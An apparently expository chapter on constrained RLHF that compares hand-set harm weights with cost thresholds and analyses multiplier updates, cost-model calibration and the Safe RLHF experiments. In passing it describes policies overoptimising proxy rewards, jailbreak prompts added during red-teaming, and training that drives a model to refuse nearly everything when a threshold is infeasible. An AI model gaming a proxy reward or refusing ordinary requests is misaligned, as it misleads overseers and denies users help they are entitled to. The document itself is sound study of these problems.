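A developer who had set the weight to 0.898 by hand would have ended up with the same policy. A hand-set weight of 0.5 gives the same policy as a threshold of 0.53, and a weight of 1.5 gives the same policy as a threshold of −0.49. Positive weights and thresholds between −1 and 1.24 correspond one to one, so in this ideal case hand-set weights can reach every policy that constrained optimisation can. The two methods differ in whether a person has to specify a weight or a threshold.

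That difference matters when the scores change. Suppose a new helpfulness model doubles the scores, so the three answers score 0, 2 and 4. With the old weight of 0.898, average harm rises to 0.83. Keeping the threshold at 0 instead raises the multiplier to 1.564, and average harm stays at 0.

Shifting the harm scores has the opposite effect. If a new cost model adds one point to every answer's harm score, the weighted sum gives the same policy as before, because every answer's total changes by the same amount. But only a policy that always refuses now meets the threshold of 0. A weight therefore depends on the scale of the scores, and a threshold depends on both the scale and the harm score's zero point.

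The two methods can also disagree about policies that are not optimal. Skalse and Abate, in *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards* (2023), prove that no weighted sum can rank all policies in the same order as a constraint, except in degenerate cases, such as when every policy meets the constraint. They care about the whole ranking because training in complex environments rarely finds the optimal policy.

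The three answers show the disagreement if we ignore the KL penalty. One policy always refuses, while another refuses two times in three and otherwise gives the full answer. Both meet the threshold of 0, so a developer who follows the constraint prefers the second, which has an average helpfulness of 0.667 rather than 0. A weighted sum with a weight of 0.898 reverses the order, scoring the first policy 0.898 and the second 0.667, because, unlike the constraint, it keeps rewarding reductions in harm below the threshold.

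Bowling, Martin and colleagues (2022), in *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*, trace this to the independence axiom of decision theory. The axiom requires that someone who prefers A to B should still prefer A after mixing each with the same third option in the same proportion. Anyone who maximises the average of a single reward satisfies it. A constraint can violate it, as the three answers show. Always refusing is better than always giving the full answer, because the full answer breaks the limit. But if both policies refuse two times in three and otherwise act as before, the second meets the limit and is more helpful than the first, so the preference reverses.

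### When the best multiplier is not enough

Spoor and colleagues state the common view that once someone knows the best multiplier, solving the unconstrained problem is equivalent to solving the constrained one. This is true with a KL penalty, because only one policy maximises the merged reward. Without the penalty, several policies can tie, and some may be poor solutions to the constrained problem.

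*Constrained MDPs and the reward hypothesis* (Szepesvári, 2020) gives an example with two states, left and right. In the left state, the policy can stay, which earns 0 on both scores, or move right, which earns 1 on the first score and −1 on the second. In the right state, it can only stay, which earns 1 on both. The policy should maximise the average of the first score while keeping the average of the second at 0 or above. Only the immediate scores count. Suppose the process starts in the left state 80% of the time.

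| Behaviour in the left state | First score | Second score | Sum with $\lambda=1$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always stay | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.4 |
| Stay 75% of the time | 0.4 | 0 | 0.4 |
| Always move | 1 | −0.6 | 0.4 |

The best feasible policy stays 75% of the time. Always staying is feasible but only half as good on the first score, and always moving breaks the constraint. No weight gives the best feasible policy a higher merged reward than both alternatives. At the best multiplier, which is 1, all three policies have the same merged reward, so an algorithm that maximises it could return any of them. With a multiplier slightly below 1, it would return the policy that always moves, and with one slightly above 1, the policy that always stays.

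Szepesvári shows that this is a general problem. A decision process with a single reward always has an optimal policy that never randomises. So if every solution to the constrained problem must randomise, the merged reward is also maximised by at least one policy that doesn't solve the constrained problem. He compares this to rock-paper-scissors. If Bob picks each move a third of the time, Alice gets the same average result whatever she does. But if she always plays rock, Bob can switch to paper and win. She can prevent this only by also playing each move a third of the time. Similarly, the right policy is the one against which changing the multiplier would bring no advantage.

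Calvo-Fullana, Paternain and colleagues (2021), in *State Augmented Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, found the same failure in a monitoring task. An agent has to spend at least a third of its time in each of two regions and as much of the rest as possible in a third place, which it must leave at every step. Choosing at random between the two available moves solves the problem. If the weights on both regions are below 1, the agent spends half its time in the third place. If one weight is above 1 and larger than the other, the agent stays in that region forever. If both equal 1, every policy earns the same reward. They also prove that the constrained solutions are always among the policies that maximise the merged reward at the best multiplier, so knowing the multiplier is enough if only one policy maximises that reward.

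How much this matters for a language model depends on its prompts. Szepesvári cites a result from Altman's book that a problem with $n$ constraints has a solution that randomises in at most $n$ states. For a language model, each prompt is a state, so one limit on harm requires randomising on at most one prompt. If that is the only prompt with a tie, and the prompt set is large, breaking the tie the wrong way hardly changes average harm. In Szepesvári's example, the miss is large because 80% of starts are in the left state.

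Pass-or-fail scores are riskier. Suppose complying with any prompt earns one point of helpfulness and one of harm, while refusing earns zero of each. If the harm penalty has a weight of 1, complying and refusing earn the same combined reward on every prompt.

### What the KL penalty repairs

Lu, Herman and Yu (2023), in *Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning*, show that adding a strongly concave term to the reward removes such ties, because it makes a balanced mixture of actions worth more than the average of its parts. In their simulated robot tasks, an algorithm with such a term gave similar results across random seeds, while other methods based on weighted sums were less stable.

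The KL penalty is a term of this kind. Suppose that in Szepesvári's example the reference policy stays or moves with equal probability. For a multiplier $\lambda$, the best policy stays $e^{(\lambda-1)/\beta}$ times as often as it moves. To stay 75% of the time it needs a ratio of 3, so

$$\lambda = 1 + \beta \ln 3$$

This gives 2.10 when $\beta=1$ and 1.11 when $\beta=0.1$. In both cases, a single weight produces the right policy, and no other policy ties with it.

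But when the penalty is weak, a small error in the multiplier changes the best policy a lot. With $\beta=0.001$, the coefficient that Bai and colleagues used, the right multiplier is 1.0011. At 0.999, 0.2% lower, the best policy stays 27% of the time instead of 75%, and the average of the second score falls from 0 to −0.38. A developer would have almost no chance of finding the right weight by hand, whereas the threshold is still 0. A training run may stop before the policy gets close to this theoretical optimum, which would make the result less sensitive to the multiplier in practice.

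Spoor and colleagues found that a fixed weight can give a cost far from the limit. They trained policies with 25 fixed weights between 0.1 and 10 and compared the best one for each limit with a weight that was updated automatically. With a cost limit of 25, the best fixed weight gave an average cost of 4.75 on one navigation task and 28.05 on another. Ties may partly explain these gaps, but so may the coarse grid of weights and the variation between runs.

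### Dented frontiers

Another known weakness of weighted sums is that they can miss points on the Pareto frontier. On the chart of policies, with average harm on the horizontal axis, all points with the same total $r-wc$ lie on a straight line with slope $w$. Maximising the weighted sum means moving this line up as far as possible while it still touches the set of points. If the frontier bulges outwards everywhere, every point on it is the last one touched by a line of some slope. If the frontier has a dent, the line rests on the dent's two edges, like a ruler laid across a bowl, so no weight selects the points inside.

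Changing the three-answer example slightly creates a dent in the frontier. Suppose the cautious answer has helpfulness of only 0.5, the policy must always give the same answer, and there is no KL penalty. The cautious answer is still on the frontier, since the refusal is less helpful and the full answer more harmful, and it is still the best choice under a limit of 0. The weighted totals are $w$ for the refusal, 0.5 for the cautious answer and $2-2w$ for the full answer. The cautious answer has the highest total only if $w$ is both at most 0.5 and at least 0.75, which is impossible.

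Methods that search for a multiplier also miss the cautious answer, because at every step they maximise a weighted sum. The policy gives the full answer when $\lambda$ is below $2/3$ and refuses when it is above, so it keeps switching between the two as the method adjusts the multiplier. The lowest ceiling that any multiplier gives is 0.667, but the best feasible policy achieves only 0.5. The difference of 0.167 is the duality gap, and several theorems give conditions under which it is zero.

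Randomising removes the dent. A policy that refuses two times in three and otherwise gives the full answer has average harm of 0 and average helpfulness of 0.667, which beats the cautious answer and closes the gap. More generally, a policy that chooses between two others by tossing a weighted coin can reach any point on the straight line between them, and this line covers the dent.

Researchers disagree about how often dents occur. *Learning to Optimize Multi-Objective Alignment Through Dynamic Reward Weighting* (2025) describes missing the dented parts of the frontier as a fundamental limitation of weighted sums in language-model training, and varies the weights during training instead. *Traversing Pareto Optimal Policies* (2024) gives an example with deterministic policies in which weighted sums miss some Pareto-optimal choices. Lu and colleagues prove that there are no dents when policies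 can randomise, which they say contradicts a belief held for more than a decade. Deterministic policies reach only the corners of the frontier, and random choices are needed to reach the flat stretches between them.

A language model already samples its answers at random, so in theory it can reach those stretches. The KL penalty doesn't bring the dents back, because the divergence of a mixture is never larger than the average divergence of the policies in it. The remaining doubt concerns the neural network. *Learning to Optimize Multi-Objective Alignment Through Dynamic Reward Weighting* points out that the relation between a policy's parameters and its average scores is highly non-linear and non-convex. This can make training difficult, but it doesn't prove that the frontier has a dent, because the frontier's shape depends only on which combinations of scores the network can reach.

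A network of limited size might still be unable to imitate a mixture of two others. A developer could toss a coin to choose between the two networks for each conversation, but would have to store and run both. Calvo-Fullana and colleagues discuss averaging all the policies from a training run in this way. They say that storing every set of parameters is impractical, and that finding a single set that behaves like the average is itself a difficult problem.

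Developers may also not want the randomised policy. Szepesvári notes that random decisions are hard to defend in many applications because they raise questions of accountability and reproducibility. In the dented example, the mixture scores better than the cautious answer, but it gives one user in three the full answer, with a harm score of 2. A developer might well prefer to give everyone the cautious answer, but can't express that preference through either a weight or a limit on average harm.

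## Choosing the threshold

A limit on average harm is a number on the cost model's scale. To choose it, a developer has to know what a score of 0 or −3 means, and comparisons between answers don't show this.

### Why raw scores have no natural zero

Because annotators compare answers to the same prompt, the zero point can even differ between prompts. A cost model could add 2 points to every answer about medicine and subtract 3 from every answer about chemistry without changing its predictions of which answer an annotator would pick. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026) therefore warns that a single score is not a probability. Uses such as safety gating, where software blocks answers that score above a cut-off, need an extra calibration step.

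Shifts of this kind affect a threshold but not a hand-set weight, and the size of the effect depends on the mix of prompts. Suppose a cost model's scores are 2 points too high on medical questions and correct elsewhere. If a tenth of the prompts are medical, the measured average harm is 0.2 points too high. If the developer later raises that share to half, the error grows to 1 point, which makes the same threshold 0.8 points stricter.

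### Safety labels as an anchor

Dai and colleagues fix the zero point with the safe-or-unsafe labels they collected. Their loss for the cost model $c$ is

$$\mathcal{L} = -\mathbb{E}\big[\log\sigma(c(x,y_+)-c(x,y_-))\big] - \mathbb{E}\big[\log\sigma(s_+\,c(x,y_+)) + \log\sigma(s_-\,c(x,y_-))\big]$$

Here $y_+$ is the answer that annotators judged more harmful, $y_-$ is the less harmful one, and $\sigma(z)=1/(1+e^{-z})$. The sign $s$ is +1 for an answer labelled unsafe and −1 for one labelled safe. The first term is the usual loss for comparisons. The label terms penalise scores on the wrong side of zero. An unsafe answer adds 0.13 to the loss if it scores 2, but 2.13 if it scores −2.

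The label terms also fit the Bradley-Terry formula. Dai and colleagues imagine an answer on the boundary between safe and unsafe, with a score of 0. Labelling an answer unsafe then means judging it more harmful than the boundary answer. Since the boundary answer scores 0 for every prompt, the labels also put scores for different prompts on a common scale. If the scores are well calibrated, an answer at 0 has a 50% chance of being unsafe and one at −3 about a 5% chance.

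What counts as unsafe depends on the instructions given to annotators, who labelled an answer safe only if it posed no risk in any of 14 categories, from hate speech to animal abuse. On test data, the cost model for the first round of training put 95.6% of answers on the correct side of zero, and the models for the next two rounds about 85%. Dai and colleagues found that using the raw output of a plain safety classifier as the cost was much less effective at reducing harm. One likely reason is that labels alone don't rank two unsafe answers.

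*Certifiable Safe RLHF* (Pandit, Ganguly and colleagues, 2025) argues that the comparisons can outweigh the labels, because five answers to one prompt produce five labels but ten comparisons. In the paper's example, one safe answer has a fixed score of −0.9, and annotators consistently judge another safe answer slightly more harmful. With two comparisons for every label, the best-fitting score for the second answer is about 0.1, which is on the unsafe side. However, the loss above adds a label term for each answer in every comparison, so the second answer has one label term per comparison. The same calculation then gives −0.45, which is on the safe side.

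Pandit and colleagues had a model trained with Safe RLHF answer 1,000 prompts, and the Safe RLHF cost model scored only 94 of the answers as safe. Their own cost model, trained on labels alone, scored 786 as safe, and human experts agreed on 714 of those. So the Safe RLHF cost model gave at least 620 answers that the experts considered safe a cost above zero, which marks them as unsafe. Pandit and colleagues attribute these errors to trigger words. For example, the model gave a cost of 0.70 to a reply that refused to help someone obtain government data and called social engineering dangerous and unethical.

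Many of their prompts were jailbreaks, requests designed to get past safety training, so the zero point may be more accurate on ordinary requests. But the pattern also appeared on XSTest, an outside benchmark that mixes harmful prompts with harmless ones that sound dangerous. The Safe RLHF cost model scored 0.07 there, compared with 0.89 for human judges, because it rated nearly everything as unsafe. The model might still rank answers well, but its zero is in the wrong place for those prompts.

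Labels can also anchor a score to something other than safety. In *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* (2026), language models rated answers on six qualities, and the researchers combined the ratings using fixed weights, such as 25% for factual correctness and 10% for safety. They then subtracted the average over all candidate answers and used two cut-offs to turn the results into labels. Zero on the combined rating therefore corresponds to an average candidate answer, whether or not it is safe. A developer who set a threshold on such a score would still be relying on hand-set weights.

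### Errors of scale and errors of shift

The previous section's example of a refusal, a cautious answer and a full answer shows how wrong cost scores affect each method. With correct scores, a weight of 0.898 and a threshold of 0 give the same policy.

| Cost scores | Weight of 0.898: refusals | Weight of 0.898: full answers | Threshold of 0: refusals | Threshold of 0: full answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
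| Correct | 38% | 19% | 38% | 19% |
| Doubled | 67% | 2% | 38% | 19% |
| 0.5 too low | 38% | 19% | 24% | 37% |

When the scores double, the fixed weight penalises harm twice as heavily, while the constrained method halves the multiplier to 0.449 and keeps the same policy. When every score is 0.5 too low, only the constrained policy changes. The method treats a true average of 0.5 as 0, so the multiplier falls to 0.523 and the share of full answers almost doubles.

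The shift is harder to notice during training because the chart of average cost would show the policy meeting its limit exactly. The developer would discover the extra full answers only by checking the policy's answers directly.

Zero is the only threshold that keeps its meaning when the scale of the cost scores changes. Dai and colleagues used 0 in their first round and −3 in the next two. If a new cost model doubled every score, a limit of −3 would correspond to −1.5 on the old scale. A developer who retrains the cost model therefore has to check any nonzero threshold for both kinds of error.

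### Thresholds against overoptimisation

Moskovitz and colleagues (ICLR 2024) used thresholds to prevent overoptimisation. They set the threshold for each score at its "proxy point", the value beyond which further increases lower real quality.

The experiments were small. The policy was GPT-2, a 2019 OpenAI model, which wrote the next line of everyday conversations from the DailyDialog dataset. One reward was METEOR, which measures how closely a line matches the one in the original conversation, based on shared words, synonyms and phrasing. The other was an intent score, which was 1 if a classifier found the same intent in both lines, such as asking a question, and 0 otherwise.

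Moskovitz and colleagues evaluated the results without human raters, using the average of six other automatic metrics, three for similarity to the original text and three for diversity. They chose these metrics because their average fell when training pushed either reward too far, and they did not intend the average to model human preferences. In one sample conversation, after a patient described a sore throat and a headache, a reply that began "What is the most important step of your quest?" got an evaluation score of 0.63, not far below the 0.70 for a reply that asked about fever.

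To find the proxy points, "Confronting Reward Model Overoptimization with Constrained RLHF" trained on one reward at a time without a KL penalty. In both cases the evaluation score rose and then fell. Because the two rewards are correlated, the best value for one depends on the other. The paper therefore fitted a surface that predicted the evaluation score from both rewards and used its highest point to set the thresholds. These thresholds worked better than the two separate peaks. The main runs used 0.23 for METEOR and 0.48 for intent.

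They then trained the policy to stay as close as possible to the original model while bringing both rewards to their thresholds $\theta_i$:

$$\min_\pi\; \mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \mathbb{E}[r_i]\ge\theta_i \;\;\text{or}\;\; \mathbb{E}[r_i]=\theta_i$$

In the inequality version, each reward had to reach at least its threshold, after which its multiplier could fall to zero. In the equality version, each reward had to match its threshold, so a multiplier could turn negative and push a reward back down. A third version maximised the weighted sum while keeping each reward below its threshold. It did worse than the other two, probably because the objective conflicted with the constraints, which made training unstable.

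To keep the multipliers under control, Moskovitz and colleagues squashed them into the range from 0 to 1, or from −1 to 1 in the equality version. They used little momentum in the updates, so that a multiplier could drop soon after the policy met its constraint. They also measured violations from the rewards the policy actually received, because the estimates that training normally uses were inaccurate early on.

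The constrained methods were compared with a weighted sum trained by proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a standard reinforcement learning algorithm. Each approach had ten preliminary runs, used to pick the best of ten weight settings for the weighted sum and to find the proxy points for the constrained methods. The weighted sum's KL coefficient adjusted automatically to hold the policy near a target distance from the original model, so this baseline was not entirely hand-weighted. With equal preliminary work, the inequality and equality versions both reached higher evaluation scores than the weighted sum. The equality version finished slightly ahead, possibly because the intent score kept rising past its threshold in the inequality version.

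Changing both thresholds by 10% in either direction made the evaluation score worse. When the researchers lowered them, the score rose faster at first but levelled off lower. When they raised them, the policy pushed the rewards past the point where they were useful. Researchers can easily make a 10% error when they estimate the location of the peak from only a few noisy runs.

Moskovitz and colleagues trained the weighted sum and the equality version of the constrained method for three times the 128,000 steps their settings were chosen for, with three runs each. The equality version was more stable, as expected, since its thresholds stop the rewards from rising indefinitely. Still, one of its three runs became unstable after about twice the normal training time. Its METEOR score fell below the threshold, and its evaluation score dropped too.

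To avoid the preliminary runs, the researchers also searched for thresholds during a single run of 256,000 steps. Ten preliminary runs and a final one would take about 1.4 million. The search used Nelder-Mead, a hill-climbing method that needs no gradients. It keeps three pairs of thresholds, trains the policy to reach each pair, measures the evaluation score there and replaces the worst pair with a more promising one. The search produced strong results, but with several caveats:

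- It had to start near the original model's own scores. Otherwise it proposed pairs that the policy could not reach, such as a very high METEOR score with a very low intent score.
- The range of reachable pairs was small, so there was a moderate chance that one of the starting pairs was already good.
- Some runs settled on a local peak instead of the best one, and at least one passed through a better region without measuring it.
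- A test with a third reward also went well, but that reward was BLEU, one of the six metrics in the evaluation score.

Dai, Chen and colleagues (2025) later questioned whether a cap on a score is the right tool. In *Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization*, they argue that such methods keep the policy close to its starting point even where the reward model is still reliable. They tested a reward model on pairs of answers and found that it picked the better one 75.9% of the time when the answers resembled its training data, but only 58.1% when they did not. On this view, the danger comes from unfamiliar answers, and a limit on the average score does not distinguish them from familiar answers that deserve their high scores.

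### Where the number can come from

For a safety constraint, the simplest threshold is the labelled boundary between safe and unsafe responses. The developer sets the limit at 0, and the annotators' instructions define what that boundary means. The method allows other limits, however. *Robust General Utility for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes the threshold as a number that the user specifies, although it uses a cost model from the Safe RLHF project.

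A developer can also measure harm relative to an existing model. Huang and colleagues require the trained policy to beat the reference model's average safety score by a margin. Both models answer the same prompts, so any shift in the scores cancels out, even if it differs between prompts. In the three-answer example, the reference model's average harm is 0.33, and a margin of 0.33 gives the same policy as a threshold of 0. The policy would not change if every score were 0.5 too low. But if the scores doubled, a margin of 0.33 would require only half as much improvement. Neither error affects a margin of zero, which requires the policy to be no worse than the reference model.

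*Offline Constrained RLHF with Multiple Preference Oracles* (2026) avoids both errors by using a proportion. It puts the constraint on helpfulness, and sets the threshold at a baseline policy's score plus 70% of the gap between that policy and a greedy one:

$$J_{\min} = \mathbb{E}_{\pi_0}[r] + 0.7\,\big(\mathbb{E}_{\text{greedy}}[r]-\mathbb{E}_{\pi_0}[r]\big)$$

If the baseline scores 1 and the greedy policy scores 3, the threshold is 2.4, which is 70% of the way from the first score to the second. Doubling every score doubles the threshold, and adding a point to every score adds a point to the threshold, so the same policies pass in each case. The greedy policy passes, so the constraint is feasible. The developer still has to judge how much helpfulness to require, and the 70% reflects that judgement.

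Relative thresholds depend on the quality of the baseline. The Safe RLHF project's starting model gave harmful answers to about 53% of the evaluation prompts, so requiring it to become only somewhat safer would have allowed many harmful answers.

An acceptable rate of harm, such as at most 2% of answers being unsafe, is easier to explain to people outside the project. A limit on the average score does not set such a rate, because policies with the same average can have very different shares of unsafe answers. The developer needs a cost that is 1 for an unsafe answer and 0 for a safe one, or a calibrated probability that the answer is unsafe. Pandit and colleagues' cost model produces scores between 0 and 1, but these can be treated as probabilities only if someone has checked their calibration.

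The right threshold also depends on the classifier's mistakes. Suppose it catches 90% of unsafe answers and wrongly flags 5% of safe ones. If 2% of answers are truly unsafe, it flags 6.7% of all answers, and most of those are false alarms. A developer who wants a true rate of 2% would therefore have to set the threshold at 6.7%. At 2%, no policy could satisfy the constraint, since even a perfectly safe one would have 5% of its answers flagged. These error rates can also change during training as the policy's answers change.

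Measuring the rate of unsafe answers precisely takes a large sample. If a developer checks 300 answers and finds none unsafe, the true rate is below 1% with 95% confidence. If they check only 30 and find none, it could still be almost 10%. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints* (2025) accounts for this uncertainty by requiring a guarantee that the trained model meets the limit with a chosen probability. The developer has to choose that probability as well as the limit.

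The remaining option is to try several thresholds and evaluate the results, as Moskovitz and colleagues did for overoptimisation. Huang and colleagues tested eight safety margins between −1.4 and 5.4, and the trained models' average safety scores improved by close to the requested amounts. The developer still has to judge which of the eight models is best. This search resembles a sweep over hand-set weights, except that each setting specifies a level of safety instead of an exchange rate.

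### When no policy meets the threshold

An exercise in the textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) compares a policy with a reward of 90 and a cost of 12 to one with a reward of 70 and a cost of 5. Under a cost budget of 8, only the second is feasible. If the budget were 4 and these were the only options, the problem would have no solution.

If no policy can meet the threshold, a constrained method keeps raising the multiplier instead of stopping to report the problem. In the three-answer example, where average harm cannot go below −1, suppose the developer sets a threshold of −1.2 and the method adds a tenth of the excess to the multiplier at each step. The excess is always at least 0.2, so the multiplier grows by at least 20 every thousand steps. The policy refuses 88% of the time when the multiplier reaches 3 and 98% when it reaches 5, and further increases have almost no effect.

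Another exercise in the book shows why helpful answers disappear. An action's reward is 3 points above average, and its cost is 0.8 points above average. With a multiplier of 2, its combined advantage is 3 − 2 × 0.8 = 1.4, so training makes the action more likely. Above a multiplier of 3.75, the advantage is negative and training makes the action less likely, even though its reward is above average.

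A policy may refuse often even when the threshold is feasible. In the three-answer example, a policy can meet a threshold of −0.9, but only by refusing 90% of the time. The multiplier then settles at about 3.2, whereas it would keep growing if the threshold were infeasible. A developer should therefore check the multiplier as well as the answers. In a method that caps the multiplier, such as Moskovitz and colleagues', an infeasible threshold would leave the multiplier stuck near its cap.

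A threshold can also be infeasible because the cost model's zero is misplaced. If the model gives refusals positive scores, as in Pandit and colleagues' example of a refusal scored 0.70, even a policy that always refuses may exceed a limit of 0. Continued training to meet the limit could then push the policy towards whatever text the cost model scores low, including text that doesn't answer the user's question.

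With several constraints, a policy may be able to meet each threshold alone but not all of them together. In the three-answer example, always giving the full answer gives an average helpfulness of 2, and always refusing gives an average harm of −1. But no policy with an average harm of at most 0 can have an average helpfulness above 1. If a developer requires an average helpfulness of at least 1.2 and an average harm of at most 0, the weights on both scores can keep growing while the policy meets neither requirement for long.

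*Every Sample Counts* (2026) pairs its safety constraint with a second constraint against refusing safe prompts. This prevents a policy from meeting the safety constraint by refusing everything, but the developer then has to set two limits that are compatible. The paper also reports that constraints learned on a dataset of about 30,000 examples did not carry over well to new prompts, so the researchers switched to one with about 330,000. A policy that meets a threshold on its training prompts can therefore miss it on new ones.

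Developers can catch some infeasible thresholds before training. They can draw many answers to each prompt from the reference model, keep the lowest-cost answer for each prompt, and average those costs. A policy that only changes how often it gives the sampled answers cannot get below this average. A trained policy might find safer answers that the sample missed, so the check cannot prove that a threshold is out of reach, but it takes much less compute than a training run. Moskovitz and colleagues searched for thresholds without such a check. They had to cap the time spent on each pair of thresholds at an eighth of the run, because otherwise the policy often spent most of its training trying to meet values that it could not reach.

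## Adjusting the multiplier during training

Once a developer has set a threshold, training still has to find the multiplier λ that brings average harm down to it. The exact formula gives the best policy for any λ, but a neural network needs many updates to get close to that policy. A primal-dual method adjusts λ before the network gets that close. It repeatedly improves the policy a little, measures average harm and adjusts λ a little.

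### The loop in Safe RLHF

Safe RLHF, the method of Dai and colleagues, repeats four steps:

1. The policy writes two answers to each prompt in a batch.
2. The reward model scores each answer for helpfulness, and the cost model scores it for harm.
3. The training algorithm, PPO, updates the policy using both scores.
4. The method compares a moving average of the harm scores with the threshold and updates λ.

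PPO works with advantages, which measure how much better an answer scored than expected. Safe RLHF estimates one advantage for helpfulness, $A_r$, and one for harm, $A_c$. Leaving out the clipping that PPO uses to keep updates small, it combines them as

$$A = \frac{A_r - \lambda A_c}{1+\lambda}$$

At $\lambda=1$ the two advantages count equally, and at $\lambda=9$ harm gets nine-tenths of the weight. Stooke, Achiam and Abbeel had already divided by $1+\lambda$ when training simulated robots in *Responsive Safety in Reinforcement Learning by PID Lagrangian Methods* (2020), because otherwise a large $\lambda$ can change the policy too much in one update.

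The division has a side effect on the KL penalty. Safe RLHF subtracts half of the penalty from the helpfulness score and adds the other half to the harm score, so its coefficient after the division is always $\beta/2$. That is equivalent to maximising

$$r - \lambda c - (1+\lambda)\,\frac{\beta}{2}\,\mathrm{KL}$$

Dai and colleagues set β to 0.1, so the KL coefficient in this formula rises from 0.1 at $\lambda=1$ to 0.5 at $\lambda=9$. A larger multiplier therefore also holds the policy closer to the reference model, which doesn't happen in the textbook version of the constrained problem.

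For the last step, write $J$ for the violation, meaning average harm minus the threshold. The printed rule is

$$\ln \lambda_{\text{new}} = \ln \lambda + \alpha\,\lambda\,J$$

where α is the multiplier's learning rate. The rule takes gradient steps on the logarithm of λ, which keeps λ above zero. It also makes λ change faster the larger it is. Suppose λ starts at 1, α is 0.01 and the violation stays at 2.

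| Updates | λ with the printed rule | λ with the ordinary rule, $\lambda+\alpha J$ |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| 25 | 2.0 | 1.5 |
| 39 | 4.3 | 1.8 |
| 45 | 8.3 | 1.9 |
| 50 | 30.7 | 2.0 |

The first doubling of λ takes about 25 updates, the second about 13 and the third about 6. In a real run, the growing penalty would normally reduce the violation well before λ reached 30. If no policy can meet the threshold, λ keeps growing at an increasing rate.

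Small multipliers have the opposite problem. If the policy has been safe for a long time and λ has fallen to 0.1, λ takes about 450 updates to return to 1 under a steady violation of 2. The moving average smooths out noise between batches, but it adds further delay because it still includes scores from answers that an earlier version of the policy wrote.

### Three rounds on Alpaca-7B

Dai and colleagues tested the method in 2023 on Alpaca-7B, a small chat model made by fine-tuning Meta's LLaMA-7B on 52,000 examples of instructions and answers. In each of three rounds, crowdworkers labelled the current model's answers, and the researchers trained new reward and cost models before running the loop. Before the second and third rounds, the researchers also attacked the current model and added the successful prompts. In one successful attack, the first-round model refused to name the ideal murder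 weapon and then described several in the same answer.

Crowdworkers judged 53.08% of Alpaca-7B's answers on the evaluation set harmful, compared with 2.45% of the final model's. In human comparisons, the final model also gained 364 Elo points for helpfulness and 238 for harmlessness. On the usual Elo scale, those leads correspond to winning about 89% and 80% of comparisons.

These gains come from the whole procedure, which includes new prompts, labels and scoring models in each round as well as the multiplier. The separate labels for helpfulness and harm also seem to have mattered. When the researchers trained on first-round answers with one overall preference label per pair, helpfulness rose notably, but harmlessness improved much less than with Safe RLHF. Crowdworkers also agreed with each other on the overall label only 61.7% of the time, compared with 69.0% for helpfulness and 66.5%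 for safety.

The researchers reset the method between rounds:

| Setting | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Threshold for average harm | 0 | −3 | −3 |
| Initial λ | 1 | 0.5 | 1 |
| Learning rate of λ (α) | 0.01 | 0.04 | 0.04 |
| Updates needed to double λ at a steady violation of 2 | about 25 | about 13 | about 7 |

The last row follows from the printed rule. By the third round, λ reacted almost four times as fast as in the first. The researchers also changed settings unrelated to the constraint. For example, they cut the weight on a term that keeps the policy close to its original instruction data from 8 to 2 and then to 1.

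New scoring models are one reason such settings may not carry over, because they can change the scale of the rewards. Stooke and colleagues point out that if every reward becomes ten times larger, the right multiplier does too. Under the ordinary rule, the initial λ and its learning rate must both grow tenfold for training to proceed as before. (Under Safe RLHF's logarithmic rule, the learning rate would have to shrink tenfold instead, because a larger λ already speeds up the update.) Stooke and colleagues removed this dependence by rescaling the cost gradient to the length of the reward gradient. Runs with rewards multiplied by 0.1, 1 and 10 then learned in nearly the same way.

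### Did it beat every fixed weight?

Dai and colleagues also trained policies on the weighted sum $r-\nu c$, with ν fixed at 0.01, 0.5, 1, 2, 5, 10 or 100. GPT-4 compared each policy's answers with those of Alpaca-7B. Weights of 5 and above favoured harmlessness at the expense of helpfulness, and weights of 0.5 and below did the reverse. Weights of 1 and 2 did better, but the researchers report smaller improvements from them than from Safe RLHF.

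In theory this shouldn't happen, because a fixed weight equal to the final multiplier has the same best policy. The paper plots λ for the first round but doesn't give its final value, and none of the seven fixed weights was chosen to match it.

The coarse grid could explain part of the result, but not all of it. In the example with three answers, a weight of 1 gives an average harm of −0.11 and a weight of 2 gives −0.70, so a grid that jumps from 1 to 2 skips a wide range of policies. A policy trained at 1.5 should be safer than the one trained at 1 and more helpful than the one trained at 2, but it shouldn't beat both of them on both measures. If Safe RLHF did, either the fixed-weight policies fell short of the frontier or GPT-4's verdicts didn't agree with the scores.

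The verdicts may be unreliable because GPT-4's instructions for judging harmlessness said that an answer that already met the safety criteria should also try to offer more helpful information. A bare refusal could therefore lose on harmlessness to an equally safe answer that explained more. This would penalise policies trained with high weights and favour balanced ones on both measures.

The values λ takes during training may matter too. Each run lasted only a few passes through the prompts, so the final policy reflects all of them. A weight of 5 from the first step could make detailed answers rare before the policy has learned to write safe detailed answers, and training can't reinforce answers that the policy no longer samples. A multiplier that starts at 1 and then adapts might avoid this. If so, the benefit comes from the schedule, and a developer could get it by changing a weight by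 hand during training.

The set-ups may also have differed. The printed formula for the weighted sum does not divide by $1+\nu$. If those runs used the ordinary KL coefficient of 0.1, the KL penalty at a weight of 10 was less than a fifth of the one Safe RLHF applies at $\lambda=10$. Safe RLHF also had an initial λ and a learning rate to tune, and the paper does not report how many values the researchers tried or whether they repeated any runs.

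Two more runs would have settled much of this. One would use the final λ as a fixed weight, with the same division and KL penalty. The other would replay the recorded values of λ step by step, without reacting to measured harm. If the first run matched Safe RLHF, the method's only advantage would be finding that value of λ. If only the second matched it, the advantage would come from how λ changed during training. The experiment usefully shows that Safe RLHF found a better trade-off than the seven fixed weights tested, but not that it would beat every fixed weight.

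### Safe RLHF as a baseline

Later papers have mostly used Safe RLHF as a baseline for new methods, so they provide little evidence about fixed weights. But their reruns of it show how much its results depend on the set-up.

*Safe Reinforcement Learning with Preference-based Constraint Inference* compared adjusting the multiplier during training with PPO trained on helpfulness alone and with a new method. Its win rates are against the starting model.

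| Method | Helpfulness win rate | Harmlessness win rate | Average reward | Average cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO, helpfulness only | 72.5% | 60.7% | 2.78 | −0.57 |
| Safe RLHF | 79.4% | 76.5% | 4.05 | −2.97 |
| New method | 80.7% | 82.1% | 4.22 | −3.03 |

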